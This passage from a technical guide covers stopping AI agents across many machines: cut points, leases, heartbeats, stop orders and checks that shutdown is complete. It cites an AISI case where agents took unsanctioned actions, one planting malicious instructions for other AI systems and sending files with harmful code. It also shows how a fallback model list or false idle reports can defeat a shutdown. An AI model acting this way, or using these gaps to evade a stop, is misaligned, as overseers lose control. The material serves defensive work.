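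Earlier in 2026, the agency also advised teams to decide before deployment who owns an agent, who approves its access and who can stop it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. These decisions are easy to overlook because the people who can cut an agent off at different points often work in different departments or companies.

### Six places to cut

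The speeds in this comparison are rough engineering estimates, except for the 35 seconds reported for OpenAI's Control Room. Timing starts when the command reaches the right control.

| Place to cut | What stops | How fast | What survives | Evidence lost | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process | The program on one node | Seconds | Other copies, queued work and the orchestrator's target | Working memory | The node's administrator |
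| Credentials and tools | The agent's access to services | Seconds to hours, depending on how often each service checks | The running agent and orders already accepted | Little | The identity team or the owner of each service |
| Link between agent and model | New output from that model | Seconds; up to 35 in Control Room | The harness, its scripts and access to other models | Little | The model's operator |
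| Network | Traffic in and out | Seconds to minutes | Programs on the machine, including a local model | Log entries that cannot reach central storage | The network team or hosting company |
| Computing allocation | Everything on the rented machines | Minutes | Stored weights and machines under other accounts | Memory and temporary disks | The account holder or cloud provider |
| Electric power | Everything on the hardware | At once, unless backup power takes over | Stored data and other sites | Memory and unsaved files | The data-centre operator |

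The cuts nearer the bottom of the table usually stop more, but they also disrupt more unrelated systems and users, and are controlled by people further from the incident. A security analyst may be able to revoke an agent's credential herself, but only the data centre's staff can open its circuit breakers.

The need to preserve evidence can determine the order of the cuts. If the agent's plan exists only in working memory, ending the process erases it. Staff who have a few minutes can revoke the credentials and isolate the machine, copy its memory, and only then end the process and release the machine. If the agent is doing serious harm every second, or its harmful work is on the machine itself, staff should end the process immediately and accept the loss of evidence. Logs reduce that loss if the agent cannot alter them, and the NCSC recommends making them immutable where possible. AISI terminated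 its runs within the hour and could still review all 122 afterwards, using automated scans of the transcripts and manual analysis. It found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs.

### The harness that switches models

Cutting the link to a model stops an agent only if the harness has no other model to call. Many developers give a harness a list of models to try in order, so that one provider's outage does not interrupt the work. Such a harness treats a deliberate cutoff like an outage. It sends the goal and the record of the work so far to the next model on the list, which continues from there.

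The replacement may be less capable, which can limit the harm. It may also come from a company that has not heard about the incident and has no reason to refuse. A refusal service such as Control Room covers the models its operator runs, so it could not by itself stop a job with access to another company's model.

An operator can close this gap by sending every model request through one gateway and refusing requests based on which agent sent them. If the operator blocks only the model the agent was using, the agent can still use the other models on the list. The network must also stop the agent from bypassing the gateway. A level 2 agent can reach another provider only if that provider is on the approved list. A level 3 agent can't reach other providers at all, but one provider may offer several models at the same address, so the operator still has to block the agent rather than the model.

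### Instructions that outlast the harness

Ending the harness does not cancel what the agent has already set in motion, such as the wholesaler's bank payments. The agents in the AISI case did things that were harder to cancel than a bank payment. One agent tried to plant malicious instructions where other AI systems might find and execute them. It also used a file-transfer service to send people messages and files, some with harmful code. AISI notified the GitHub users the model had interacted with, contacted other affected parties, and found no evidence of resulting real-world harm.

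Agents that can only read may also leave work in progress. Heaton points out that fetching a web page can trigger a confirmation, a password reset or a webhook (an automatic message from one program to another). An inventory of pending work therefore has to cover what an agent requested as well as what it wrote.

If staff do not know how far an agent has got, they need to block its inference requests and also stop the harness and its scripts. They can then search the logs for requests sent to outside parties and ask the recipients to cancel them.

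### A worked example with 200 agents

A company runs 200 agents on ten nodes, with 20 on each. Each agent uses one of 12 credentials to access the company's business systems. Eight of the credentials are shared by 15 agents each, and the other four by 20 each. The agents call three model endpoints, the network addresses where programs send requests to a model. Endpoint A serves 100 agents, B serves 60 and C serves 40.

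A bad update reaches five agents on four nodes. All five use credential 7, which has 20 users. Four call endpoint A and one calls endpoint B. The accounts department's log shows that credential 7 was used to download records from four network addresses, but not which of the agents sharing it did so.

In this comparison, "stopped" means an agent can no longer continue its task, even if its process is still running. A bystander is a sound agent that the cut also stops. The figures assume that harnesses do not switch models.

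| Cut | Faulty agents stopped | Bystanders | What staff must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| End the five processes | 5 of 5 | 0 | Which five agents are faulty |
| Revoke credential 7 | 5 of 5 | 15 | The credential in the log |
| Isolate four nodes | 5 of 5 | 75 | The addresses in the log |
| Close endpoint A | 4 of 5 | 96 | Which model most of the faulty agents call |
| Close all three endpoints | 5 of 5 | 195 | Only that some agent is faulty |
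| Cut power to all ten nodes | 5 of 5 | 195 | Only that some agent is faulty |

Staff do not know which five agents are faulty, so their best choice is to revoke credential 7. Closing endpoint A is worse because it stops more sound agents, 96 in all, and misses a faulty one. If each agent had had its own identity, staff could have identified all five faulty agents from the log and stopped only those.

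The example is typical for this company. If one agent chosen at random goes wrong, revoking its credential stops 16 other agents on average:

(120 × 14 + 80 × 19) / 200 = 16

Closing its endpoint stops 75 others on average:

(100 × 99 + 60 × 59 + 40 × 39) / 200 = 75

A narrow cut is also easier to justify on weak evidence. Suppose an idle agent costs the company $100 an hour, the faulty agents would do $50,000 of damage an hour, and staff need an hour to investigate. Revoking credential 7 idles all 20 agents that use it, so a false alarm costs $2,000. By the formula for deciding whether to stop at once or investigate first, revoking it at once is worthwhile when the probability of a real fault exceeds 3.8%. Closing all three endpoints costs $20,000 if the alarm is false and is worthwhile only when that probability exceeds 29%.

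These figures assume the inventory is correct. If a developer lent one of the five agents a thirteenth credential for a test and never recorded it, that agent keeps working after staff revoke credential 7. If the harnesses switch models automatically, closing endpoint A may not stop any agents. Its 100 agents move to B and C, which then serve 200 agents instead of 100, and the extra load may slow the sound agents without stopping any of the faulty ones.

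### Commercial kill switches

Several companies market kill switches for agents. In 2026 they included CrowdStrike, a security company whose software runs on customers' computers, and MuleSoft, whose software connects business applications. A program on the computer is well placed to end a process or isolate the machine, while a gateway between applications can refuse an agent's requests to tools and models. The companies' promises about speed and coverage are vendor claims, and they can hold only for agents that the product can detect and control.

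The main criticism of such products is that a customer must first know which agent to stop. Being able to halt any agent in a second is little help if 20 agents share an account and the log shows only the account. Heaton, whose consultancy sells AI reviews, argues that giving each agent a separate identity lets a company find the one behind odd behavior and switch it off. He suggests asking suppliers whose identity an agent uses, what they log and how the customer can turn the agent off. A buyer can also test a product by starting a harmless agent outside the usual process and checking whether it appears on the vendor's list.

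## Getting the stop order to every machine

After choosing where to cut the system off, an operator still has to do it on every node. A controller can push the stop order to all nodes, each node can keep checking a shared flag, or each node can run on a lease that expires unless renewed. These designs differ most in what happens when messages get lost. A node that waits for a pushed order keeps running until the order arrives, while a node on a lease stops if its renewals don't arrive.

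### Pushing the order

In a push design, the controller sends the stop order to each node on a list. A node that receives the order ends its AI processes and sends an acknowledgement. The controller resends the order to any node that has not replied. This is the fastest method inside a working data centre, since most nodes can receive the order within about a second.

When a stop order goes to many machines, a few may not receive it. Suppose each of 10,000 nodes has a 99.9% chance of receiving the order. On average, 10,000 × 0.001 = 10 nodes miss it, and the chance that every node receives it is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. If 0.1% of the acknowledgements are also lost, about 10 more nodes stop without the controller receiving confirmation. That leaves staff with about 20 unconfirmed nodes, about half of which are still running.

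If losses were random, a second attempt would leave 0.01 nodes running on average. Losses are often not random, because a node that missed the first message may have a frozen operating system or a failed network switch that blocks the second one too. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) notes that a single offline agent makes a push that waits for every reply either hang or fail open, meaning that access continues.

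Pushing a stop order also depends on having a complete list of machines, because a machine missing from the list gets no order even if the network delivers every message. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes a shutdown controller for tests of AI agents that uses its records to find related work, cancel running and pending tasks, disable schedules and revoke access. According to the paper, the controller may also have to interrupt unrelated tasks if those records are incomplete. It can stop only activity that is still under the evaluator's control.

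### The two generals problem

Two machines that communicate over an unreliable link can never both be certain that they will act together, however many acknowledgements they exchange. Computer scientists proved this in 1975. The usual illustration is two generals camped on opposite sides of an enemy valley, who win only if they attack at the same time and whose messengers may be captured on the way across. The first general sends a time for the attack and won't attack until he gets a reply. The second general can't tell whether his reply arrived, so he wants a confirmation, which can also be lost.

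The proof works by removing messages one at a time. Suppose some fixed plan succeeds, and consider the last message that gets through. Its sender cannot tell whether it arrived, so he attacks either way. The recipient must then also attack either way, or one army would sometimes attack alone. The plan therefore works without that message. The same argument applies to each earlier message, until none are left. The generals would then have to agree on a time to attack without communicating, which is impossible.

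Shutdown is easier than the two generals problem because a node can stop alone without harming the plan. Each node should therefore stop as soon as the order arrives, without waiting for confirmation. An acknowledgement proves that a node received the order, but the operator has no guarantee that every node will receive it and reply by a given time. A node that doesn't reply may have missed the order, stopped but had its reply lost, or crashed earlier. The operator needs other evidence to tell which.

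### Checking a shared flag

With polling, the operator sets a flag in one place and each node reads it at a fixed interval. The operator doesn't need a list of nodes, because even an unrecorded node reads the flag if its software includes the check. A failed read delays the stop by one interval. If 10,000 nodes read the flag every 15 seconds, the store that holds it has to handle 667 reads a second, and a node with a working connection stops within about 15 seconds. OpenAI's Control Room applies a similar check when a job requests output from a model.

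Checking for a stop order before every action leaves less time for harm but slows the work. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) notes that asking a central service whether a token is still valid adds a network step to each transaction. But a service that validates tokens by itself may have no practical way to learn that someone has revoked one. The paper also considers tokens that last only about five minutes, so agents must keep requesting new ones.

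Polling still needs a rule for a node that cannot read the flag. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) describes a similar case in the Andrew file system, where users' machines kept copies of files and the server notified them when a file changed. If the server could not reach a machine, it let the change go ahead, and the machine might keep using its old copy. A poll every ten minutes limited how long that lasted. If stop orders worked the same way, a node that missed the push could run for another ten minutes. If its polls also failed, and the software treated a failed poll as permission to keep running, it could run indefinitely.

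### How a lease works

A lease changes that default. Gray and Cheriton designed leases for file copies. A machine with a ten-second lease on a file could use its copy without asking the server, and the server would not let anyone change the file until the machine agreed or the lease ran out. A crashed machine could therefore delay a change by only a few seconds. When nobody else was using a file, a ten-second lease cut the checking traffic by 90% compared with checking on every use.

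For an AI system, a lease works in four steps:

1. A renewal service grants each node a lease of, say, 60 seconds.
2. The node requests a renewal every 15 seconds, and each success restarts the 60 seconds.
3. To stop the system, the operator tells the renewal service to refuse.
4. The last lease runs out, and a supervisor program on the node ends or freezes the AI's processes.

The stop order has to reach only the renewal service. Gray and Cheriton used the same idea for widely shared files such as system commands. Their server regularly broadcast an extension of every machine's lease on these files. When it needed to change a file, it left that file out of the next broadcast, so it didn't have to contact each machine or record which ones held the lease.

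This is a dead-man's design like Maertens's mill circuit, but a lease's expiry doesn't physically stop the machine as the circuit's falling weight does. Either the node has to stop itself when the lease expires, or the services it depends on have to refuse its requests afterwards.

*A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* (Metere, 2026) presents a product that enforces lease expiry on the node. It wraps a supervisor around every process of a large parallel computation and checks the lease ten times a second. The supervisor freezes the process if the lease lapses and resumes it if a lease returns. If the node's security hardware reports tampering, the supervisor kills the process. An early version failed a test attack in which 15 simulation processes kept running after their supervisors were killed. The current version finds every descendant of the process, freezes them all, looks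 again for new ones, and only then kills them. The evidence comes from the vendor's own tests.

A supervisor that shares an operating system with the AI can freeze or be compromised along with it. *Principles for new ASI Safety Paradigms* (Wittkotter and Yampolskiy, 2021) proposes watchdogs that are physically separate from a computer's main processor and operating system, and dead-man's switches that trigger if someone tampers with the kill switch. These proposals are meant for a hypothetical superintelligence, but a separate watchdog would also help with an ordinary crash.

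*Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) leaves enforcement to the services that agents use. A parent agent signs a short message, called a heartbeat, every few seconds. Its sub-agents must attach a recent heartbeat to every request, and each service checks the signature and age without contacting a central authority. Once someone stops the parent, its last heartbeat becomes too old and services refuse all requests from its sub-agents.

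Deochake tried this with five agents running on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. With ordinary one-hour tokens, the agents made 175 more tool calls in the 45 seconds after their parent was killed, and they could have continued for most of an hour. With heartbeats, they made 48 calls in 12 seconds and none after that. In another test, a worker received a malicious instruction to ignore authentication errors. It kept trying, but all ten attempts failed. Like any method that cuts off credentials, heartbeats leave the agent itself running. The method also fails if someone copies the parent's signing key, because they can then produce heartbeats.

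Even a node that follows the protocol can act after its lease ends. It may check the lease, freeze for two minutes because the machine has run short of memory, then resume and send a payment. Only fencing, where the bank or database rejects the late request, prevents this.

### How long a node can keep running

The longest running time follows from the lease length L, the longest message delay d, and the clock error e. Suppose the renewal service sends its last renewal at time zero and the operator shuts off renewals a moment later. The renewal reaches the node after at most d seconds. The node then counts off L seconds, which takes L + e seconds of real time if its clock runs slow. The node therefore stops after at most

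T = L + d + e

With a 60-second lease, a two-second delay and one second of clock error, a node can take up to 63 seconds to stop. Most nodes stop sooner, because they last renewed their leases up to 15 seconds before the cutoff.

The weak point in this formula is d, since a message can sit in an overloaded queue for minutes. Metere's nodes avoid the problem by timing the lease from when they send the renewal request. The node sends this request before the service grants it, so however long the reply takes, the lease ends no later than L after the grant, apart from clock error. Gray and Cheriton got a similar result by subtracting the message delay and an allowance for clock error from the lease.

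Clock error matters little if the node measures a duration. According to Deochake, an ordinary quartz clock drifts by about 1.7 seconds a day, or roughly a thousandth of a second over 60 seconds. Clock error matters much more if the lease expires at a set time of day, such as 14:01:00, because a node whose clock is 30 seconds behind runs 30 seconds too long. A node whose clock is ahead stops early, which is safe but disruptive. In Deochake's system, with a heartbeat every 10 seconds and a maximum age of 30 seconds, the limit is 40 seconds plus the clock error. In tests, the measured time was 39.2 seconds with accurate clocks and 70 seconds when the checking service's clock was 30 seconds slow.

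A time limit alone does not cap how much an agent can do before it stops. Parakhin, who works at the identity company Okta, simulated agents that make 100 requests per unit of time. After someone withdrew an agent's permission, it made 6,000 further requests under a lease of 60 units, 2,400 if it checked a flag, and 500 if a push reached it after five units. When each permission covered only 50 requests, an agent made at most 50 however fast it worked. But with only this request limit, an agent that makes one request an hour could continue for two days. Using both limits restricts both how long an agent can continue and how many requests it can make, although Parakhin's figures come only from simulation.

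Pushed stop orders and leases also complement each other. If the 10,000 nodes in the earlier example have 60-second leases and the operator only stops renewals, the nodes run on for an average of 52.5 seconds each, or 146 hours of machine time in total. If the operator stops renewals and then pushes an order that takes one second to arrive, 9,990 nodes stop almost at once and the other ten stop when their leases end, which cuts the total to about three hours.

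### False stops

A shorter lease stops a faulty system sooner, but it also stops more healthy nodes by accident. Suppose 10,000 nodes request renewal every 15 seconds and 1% of attempts fail independently. A 60-second lease gives a node three chances to renew, at 15, 30 and 45 seconds, because an attempt at 60 seconds comes too late. The probability that all three fail is 0.01³, or one in a million. The nodes make 10,000 × 240 = 2.4 million attempts an hour, so about 2.4 healthy nodes stop each hour.

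| Lease | Chances to renew | False stops per hour | Average time between false stops | Longest running time after renewals end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 1 | 24,000 | 0.15 seconds | 33 seconds |
| 45 seconds | 2 | 240 | 15 seconds | 48 seconds |
| 60 seconds | 3 | 2.4 | 25 minutes | 63 seconds |
| 75 seconds | 4 | 0.024 | 42 hours | 78 seconds |
| 90 seconds | 5 | 0.00024 | 174 days | 93 seconds |

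Each extra chance to renew cuts false stops by a factor of 100 and adds 15 seconds to the running time. The operator can get the same benefit without a longer lease by renewing more often. A 60-second lease with renewals every 10 seconds also gives five chances, which results in about 0.00036 false stops an hour but raises traffic from 667 to 1,000 requests a second.

That traffic puts little load on the system if the messages are small. In Kubernetes, a widely used orchestrator, nodes once sent their full status every 10 seconds. The design proposal *KEP-589* explains that a status record could exceed 15 kilobytes and that the central database stored a complete new copy each time. With 10,000 nodes, the database would have to write 15 megabytes a second. The project moved the heartbeat into a small lease record. Deochake's heartbeats are 168 bytes each.

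According to Kubernetes' *Node Status*, a node renews its lease every 10 seconds and the default timeout is 40 seconds, which gives the node three chances to renew. When the lease lapses, the orchestrator treats the node as failed and sends it no new work. By the defaults in KEP-589, it starts to evict the node's programs after five minutes. But the eviction order has to reach the node, and a node that has lost contact may keep running its programs without receiving it. The lease is therefore not a dead-man's switch, and an operator who wants the node to stop itself has to add that separately.

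### When many renewals fail at once

The table assumes that losses are independent, but they are not independent in a large outage. With a 90-second lease, random losses cause about two false stops a year. If the renewal service fails for five minutes once a year, all 10,000 nodes stop, which is about 5,000 times as many false stops as random losses cause. Lengthening the lease from 60 to 90 seconds does not prevent these stops.

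Amazon's cloud had a failure of this kind on 19 and 20 October 2025. In the first phase, a database in northern Virginia returned errors for nearly three hours, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?* explains that the software managing Amazon's rented servers keeps a lease for each physical machine and relied on that database to record the machines' state, so leases began to time out. Even after the database recovered, the backlog of pending leases was so large that new requests timed out too, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*. Engineers restarted the management software to clear the queues, and restoring every lease took about three hours. The leases governed which machines Amazon could assign to customers, so new servers failed to start. If the leases had been permissions to run, working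 servers could have stopped as well.

If a lease is long enough to outlast a five-minute outage, stopping a faulty node can also take more than five minutes. It is usually better to run several renewal servers with separate power and networks. But if any one of seven servers can renew a lease, the operator has to shut off all seven to stop the system. Metere's design instead requires a quorum. With seven servers, five must agree, so the system survives the loss of two, and an operator can end all renewals by halting any three. With only two or three servers, all must agree, and a single failure pauses the whole system. Nodes should also spread out their retries after an outage, so that 10,000 requests don't arrive at once.

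### Choosing what to do in a network split

In a network split, some nodes lose contact with the renewal service but keep running and can still reach one another and perhaps some users. They can either keep serving or stop. They receive no message from the operator whether or not a stop has been ordered, so they must behave the same way in both cases. Software that keeps working through a harmless split will therefore also keep working through one when the operator is trying to shut it down.

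How long a node should run without contact depends on what it can do. A translation service with no tools might reasonably run for hours. An agent that can move money or change software should stop within a minute or two, unless people depend on it so heavily that stopping it is more dangerous than letting it run. As a middle course, Metere's rules allow reversible actions at any time and irreversible ones only under a current lease, although in practice the supervisor pauses the whole process when the lease lapses. The wholesaler's purchasing agent could keep drafting orders during a network split and send them when contact returns.

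In Deochake's design, a parent agent can sign heartbeats in advance for a sub-agent that is about to go offline. An hour's supply keeps the sub-agent working for an hour, but the operator may be unable to stop it during that time, so Deochake advises keeping the supply short.

If machines stop whenever renewals fail to arrive, an attacker who can block the renewals can shut down the service. Deochake's security analysis doesn't cover such attacks. The operator of an important service has to protect the renewal network as carefully as the service itself.

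### Inference and training

Nodes that miss a stop order can keep running inference, but they usually can't continue a large training job. Inference instances work independently, so if ten nodes miss a pushed order and each holds a complete instance, all ten continue to answer requests. In most large training jobs, every node processes a share of the data, and the nodes must combine their results before any of them can begin the next step. If 9,990 nodes stop, the ten that missed the order can't continue without the others' results.

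That dependence makes training easy to interrupt and false stops disruptive. With the 60-second lease, a node stops by accident every 25 minutes. If restarting a node takes 10 minutes, an inference service is missing an average of 0.4 of its 10,000 nodes, which users will not notice. A training job on the same nodes would lose 10 of every 35 minutes and would also have to repeat any work done since its last checkpoint. The 90-second lease reduces this to one interruption in about six months. Freezing also helps, because a frozen process stays in memory while the rest of the job waits. Metere found that supervision added about three seconds to the start of a simulation and did not slow it after that, but the simulation had only 16 processes, far fewer than a job on 10,000 nodes.

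A stalled job can start again if the scheduling software replaces the missing nodes, so the operator has to cancel the job there too.

When there is time for an orderly stop, the nodes should all stop after the same step so that they save a consistent checkpoint. Training software can arrange this without solving the two generals problem by including the stop flag in the results the nodes exchange at every step. One node reads the flag, the exchange carries it to the others, and they all save and quit after that step. If the exchange fails, none of them can go on to the next step anyway.

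Reinforcement learning combines both kinds of work. Some nodes run agents that attempt tasks with tools, and others use the outcomes to update the weights. Halting the updates stops the model from learning, but the agents can keep acting with the weights they have loaded until they also receive the stop order or their lease expires.

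## Confirming that everything has stopped

After sending a stop order, staff have to check whether the system has stopped. Computer scientists call this problem termination detection. A distributed computation has ended only when every process is idle and no message that could wake one is in transit. A task waiting in a job queue counts as a message in transit.

This definition assumes that an idle process wakes only when a message arrives from another process, a rule that Matocha and Camp (1998) state in *A taxonomy of distributed termination detection algorithms*. AI services break this rule because a timer can start a job at 06:00 without any message, and customers can send requests at any moment. Staff therefore have to block new requests and cancel the timers before using the methods below. Otherwise, work may start again after the methods show that everything has stopped.

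### Why asking each node fails

Suppose a program checks nodes A, B and C in turn to see whether they are idle. A reports that it is idle. B, which is still working, sends A a task, finishes its own work, and then reports that it is idle. C has been idle all along and reports the same. Each report was true when the node sent it, but A is now working on B's task.

Querying all three nodes at once doesn't solve the problem, because they share no clock. Their replies would describe slightly different moments, and B's task could be on its way to A while all three were idle. In 1980 Nissim Francez proposed freezing the whole computation before inspecting it. Matocha and Camp count the freeze as a drawback because it interrupts useful work. That hardly matters in a shutdown, but the method requires every node to freeze when instructed.

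### Waiting for acknowledgements

Dijkstra and Scholten (1979) devised a method, which they published in 1980, for work that starts at one node and spreads as nodes hand tasks to others. An agent that starts sub-agents works this way. The method has four rules:

1. A node owes one acknowledgement for every message it receives.
2. When a node that owes nothing receives a message, the sender becomes its parent.
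3. The node can acknowledge later messages whenever it likes, but it holds back the one it owes its parent until it has finished its own work and received an acknowledgement for every message it sent.
4. When the starting node has received all its acknowledgements, the work it handed out has ended.

Say a purchasing agent R asks A to restock a warehouse. A asks B to compare suppliers and C to check prices, and B then sends C a question. C's parent is A, so C can acknowledge B's question at once. B finishes and acknowledges A. C is still checking prices, so A has to wait, and so does R. When C finishes, it acknowledges A, and A acknowledges R. The agents have exchanged four messages and four acknowledgements.

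In the original notation, C is the number of acknowledgements a node has yet to send, and D is the number it has yet to receive. A node may send an acknowledgement if C > 1, or if C = 1 and D = 0. The links from each unfinished node to its parent form a tree with the starting node at its root, so the starting node is still waiting for at least one acknowledgement as long as any node is unfinished. Dijkstra and Scholten prove that the starting node always receives its last acknowledgement eventually once the whole system has stopped, and never before then.

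The method has to be part of the software from the start, since nobody can reconstruct during an emergency which acknowledgements are outstanding. It also doesn't handle crashes. If B crashes before it acknowledges A, R waits forever. That is safer than wrongly declaring that everything has stopped, but it leaves staff not knowing whether it has.

### Counting messages twice

Friedemann Mattern published a counting method in 1987 that needs no acknowledgements and no single starting node. Each node counts the messages it sends and the messages it receives. A checking program collects and totals these counts in repeated rounds, and each node reports only when it is idle. The program declares that everything has stopped only if the total received in one round equals the total sent in the next.

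In this example, the entries for each node are messages sent and received.

| Round | A | B | C | Total sent | Total received | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12, 9 | 7, 10 | 5, 5 | 24 | 24 | Nothing to compare with yet |
| 2 | 14, 10 | 7, 10 | 5, 5 | 26 | 25 | Refuse: 24 received, then 26 sent |
| 3 | 14, 10 | 7, 10 | 5, 6 | 26 | 26 | Refuse: 25 received, then 26 sent |
| 4 | 14, 10 | 7, 10 | 5, 6 | 26 | 26 | Declare the end: 26 received, then 26 sent |

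The totals match in round 1, although A is still working. Just after A answered, a message from C woke it, and A then sent B a message, which B handled before answering. The program counted C's message as sent but not received, and A's message as received but not sent, so the two errors cancelled out. By round 2, A has sent C a message that has not yet arrived, and the program correctly does not report that the work has ended. The work has ended by round 3, but the program needs one more round to confirm this.

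To see why the comparison works, take a moment t between two rounds. Let R₁ be the total received in the earlier round and S₂ the total sent in the later one. Let R(t) and S(t) be the true totals at t. Counts never fall, and no message arrives before someone sends it, so

R₁ ≤ R(t) ≤ S(t) ≤ S₂

If R₁ = S₂, all four numbers are equal. Since R(t) = S(t), nothing was in transit at t. Since R₁ = R(t), no node had received anything since answering in the earlier round, so every node was still idle.

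Kale (2018) explains in *Deadlock detection* that Charm++, a system for writing parallel programs, counts the messages created and processed on each processor to detect when a program has gone quiet. A program can also go quiet because its parts are stuck waiting for one another, and a single message from outside might start it again.

A forced stop, unlike an orderly one, erases the message counts of the process it ends. If staff kill B after round 4, the remaining totals are 19 sent and 16 received, and they will never match. One remedy is to keep the counts outside the AI's processes, for example in the software that carries the messages. Another is to track each pair of nodes separately. *A Fault-Tolerant Version of Safra's Termination Detection Algorithm* (Fokkink, Karlos and Tatman, 2026) does this with a token that idle nodes pass round a ring. When a node crashes, the others discard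 the counts of messages they exchanged with it, and its messages must no longer wake them, which is a form of fencing.

These algorithms are easy to get wrong. Fokkink and colleagues used software to explore the possible behaviours of their design and found a subtle bug in the version they had published earlier. They also report that someone else's improvement to the same algorithm could signal termination too soon. An operator should therefore use a well-tested implementation instead of writing one during an incident.

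### When a node does not answer

A silent node may have crashed, or it may just be slow. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020), a set of lecture notes, uses an example with two processes to show that nobody can tell which without further information. One process waits for a message from the other, which either has crashed or is running but has had its messages delayed. Until a message arrives, the waiting process receives nothing in either case. If it reports a crash, it will be wrong when the messages were only delayed, and if it never reports one, it will miss a real crash.

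Fokkink and colleagues note that if the maximum delay is known, engineers can build a perfect failure detector, which never mistakes a running node for a crashed one and eventually notices every crash. Real networks usually have typical delays but no guaranteed maximum. If 99.99% of replies arrive within two seconds, checking 10,000 running nodes with a two-second timeout will wrongly report about one of them as crashed in each round.

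Confirming that everything has stopped is even harder when nodes can restart. *On Detecting Termination in the Crash-Recovery Model* (Freiling, Majuntke and Mittal) shows that termination detection is impossible when processes may crash and recover and messages may take any length of time to arrive. Only a weaker version of the problem can be solved, in which the detector may be wrong a limited number of times before it settles on the right answer. AI services routinely restart failed nodes, so their operators should treat any declaration that the system has stopped as provisional.

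There are two practical ways to deal with the uncertainty. With the 60-second lease described earlier, a node stops within about 63 seconds whether or not it can reply, as long as its supervisor works. Staff can also cut a silent node's power through a separate management connection, so they no longer need to know whether it had crashed.

### When the reports may be false

All these algorithms assume that nodes report accurately. In the counting example, an attacker who controls C could make it report "idle" with the correct counts, 5 and 6, while it keeps computing, and round 4 would still produce a false confirmation that everything had stopped. A bug can have the same result. If a program starts a second process that the counting software doesn't track, the node's report will be false.

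Engineers call a fault that makes a node give false information a Byzantine failure. In 1998, Matocha and Camp found no termination-detection algorithm that could handle one. Machines can agree on a value despite false reports if more than two-thirds of them are reliable, or if they use unforgeable signatures on their messages. But even if 9,999 reliable nodes agree, they cannot observe whether the ten-thousandth is computing. They can only report which messages they exchanged with it. If a node may be compromised, staff need evidence from equipment that the node cannot control.

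### Evidence from outside the system

Only some of that equipment exists. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) rated the tools that governments would need to enforce a halt on AI work. They saw no technological obstacle to inspecting data centres or monitoring them continuously. They gave their lowest rating to monitoring through features built into the chips and through software, though they think the latter may be easier to subvert. The ratings are preliminary estimates and concern governments checking other people's machines. An operator checking its own machines has an easier job.

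Network switches record traffic independently of the nodes. A model split across several nodes cannot produce output without constant traffic between them, so a lack of traffic is good evidence that it has stopped. However, the nodes in a rack may be joined by special links that bypass the ordinary switches, and a small model that fits on one machine can run without any traffic between nodes. Encrypted traffic that looks like routine maintenance may also be something else.

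Power meters detect busy servers best when they are close to the machines. Suppose a server draws 2 kilowatts when idle and 10 when busy. Ten thousand idle servers draw 20 megawatts, and a site meter with an error of 0.5% can be wrong by 100 kilowatts, enough to hide 12 busy servers. On a rack of four servers, a single busy one doubles the reading from 8 to 16 kilowatts. Even a rack meter can miss a harness that is calling a model somewhere else, because the harness itself needs very little computing.

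Billing records can reveal rented machines and model accounts that nobody listed. They come from the supplier, so an agent that has altered the operator's logs has probably not altered the bill. But they often arrive hours or days late, and they omit hardware the operator owns, free services, and anything charged to someone else's account. A reserved server costs the same whether it is busy or idle, so its bill doesn't show whether it is in use.

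In hardware attestation, a security chip signs a statement of what software a machine has loaded, using a key that the software cannot read. The checker sends a fresh random number for the chip to include, so that nobody can reuse an old statement. This can show that a machine has started in a bare maintenance system with no AI software. It can miss programs loaded after the measurement, as well as flaws in the security chip or the machine's built-in software. It also doesn't cover machines that staff don't know about, because the checker never sends them a request.

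An inspector can also visit a site and see that a server has no power and its network cable is unplugged. This is more direct evidence than any remote report. But a running server looks much the same whatever it runs, and the inspector sees only one site. Checking 10,000 servers at one a minute takes 167 hours. If a random sample of 300 are all off, the inspector can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the 10,000 are still on, but that could still mean dozens of servers. If only one server is running, the sample has a 3% chance of including it.

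### Declaring the shutdown complete

The value of each check depends on where something might still be running. Suppose that after the stop order there is an 18% chance that something is still running on a machine in the inventory, and a 2% chance that it is running only on a machine missing from the inventory. The percentages below are invented for illustration, and each row shows the case where the check finds nothing wrong.

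| Step | Share of survivors it would find on listed machines | Share it would find on unlisted machines | Chance that something still runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Block new requests, cancel timers and list instructions already sent outside | – | – | 20% |
| 2. Get a reply from every listed node, and cut power to silent ones | 50% | 0% | 12% |
| 3. Count messages until two consecutive rounds match | 50% | 0% | 7.5% |
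| 4. Check switch records and rack power meters | 90% | 0% | 3.0% |
| 5. Search bills and suppliers' logs for unknown machines and accounts | 0% | 50% | 1.8% |
| 6. Inspect the machines and check their attestations | 80% | 0% | 1.3% |
| 7. Keep watching traffic, power and bills for a week | 50% | 50% | 0.7% |

The calculation for step 2 shows how the figures arise. Of 100 such shutdowns, 80 leave nothing running, 18 leave something running on a listed machine, and 2 leave something running on an unlisted one. The replies expose 9 of the 18, so the other 91 shutdowns pass. Of those 91, 11 (12%) still have something running.

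After step 4, four-fifths of the remaining chance that something is still running comes from unlisted machines. The inspection in step 6 is probably the most expensive check in the table, but it lowers the chance by only half a percentage point because it covers machines that staff have already checked three times. An operator short of time should search for missing machines first. If the operator suspects that the nodes are compromised, steps 2 and 3 provide almost no reassurance, and the inspection becomes much more useful.

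Someone who did not carry out the shutdown should sign the declaration. It should state the time, the machines and accounts it covers, the evidence for each, and anything unresolved, such as a bank payment that nobody has been able to cancel. H.R. 9917 would require a similar confirmation after a federal stop order. The declaration should name the person who will withdraw it if staff later find something it missed. After OpenAI halted its research agents in July 2026, for example, staff found a checkpoint days later.

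## Preventing automatic restarts

Like the orchestrator, backups and machines that were offline during the shutdown can bring a stopped AI system back. An agent may still get into other services with tokens that work after staff revoke its passwords.

### How an orchestrator replaces a deleted copy

*Controllers*, a documentation page for the orchestrator Kubernetes, compares the system's control loop to a thermostat, which switches the heating on or off to bring a room closer to a set temperature. The equivalent of the set temperature in Kubernetes is a desired state, such as six copies of a program.

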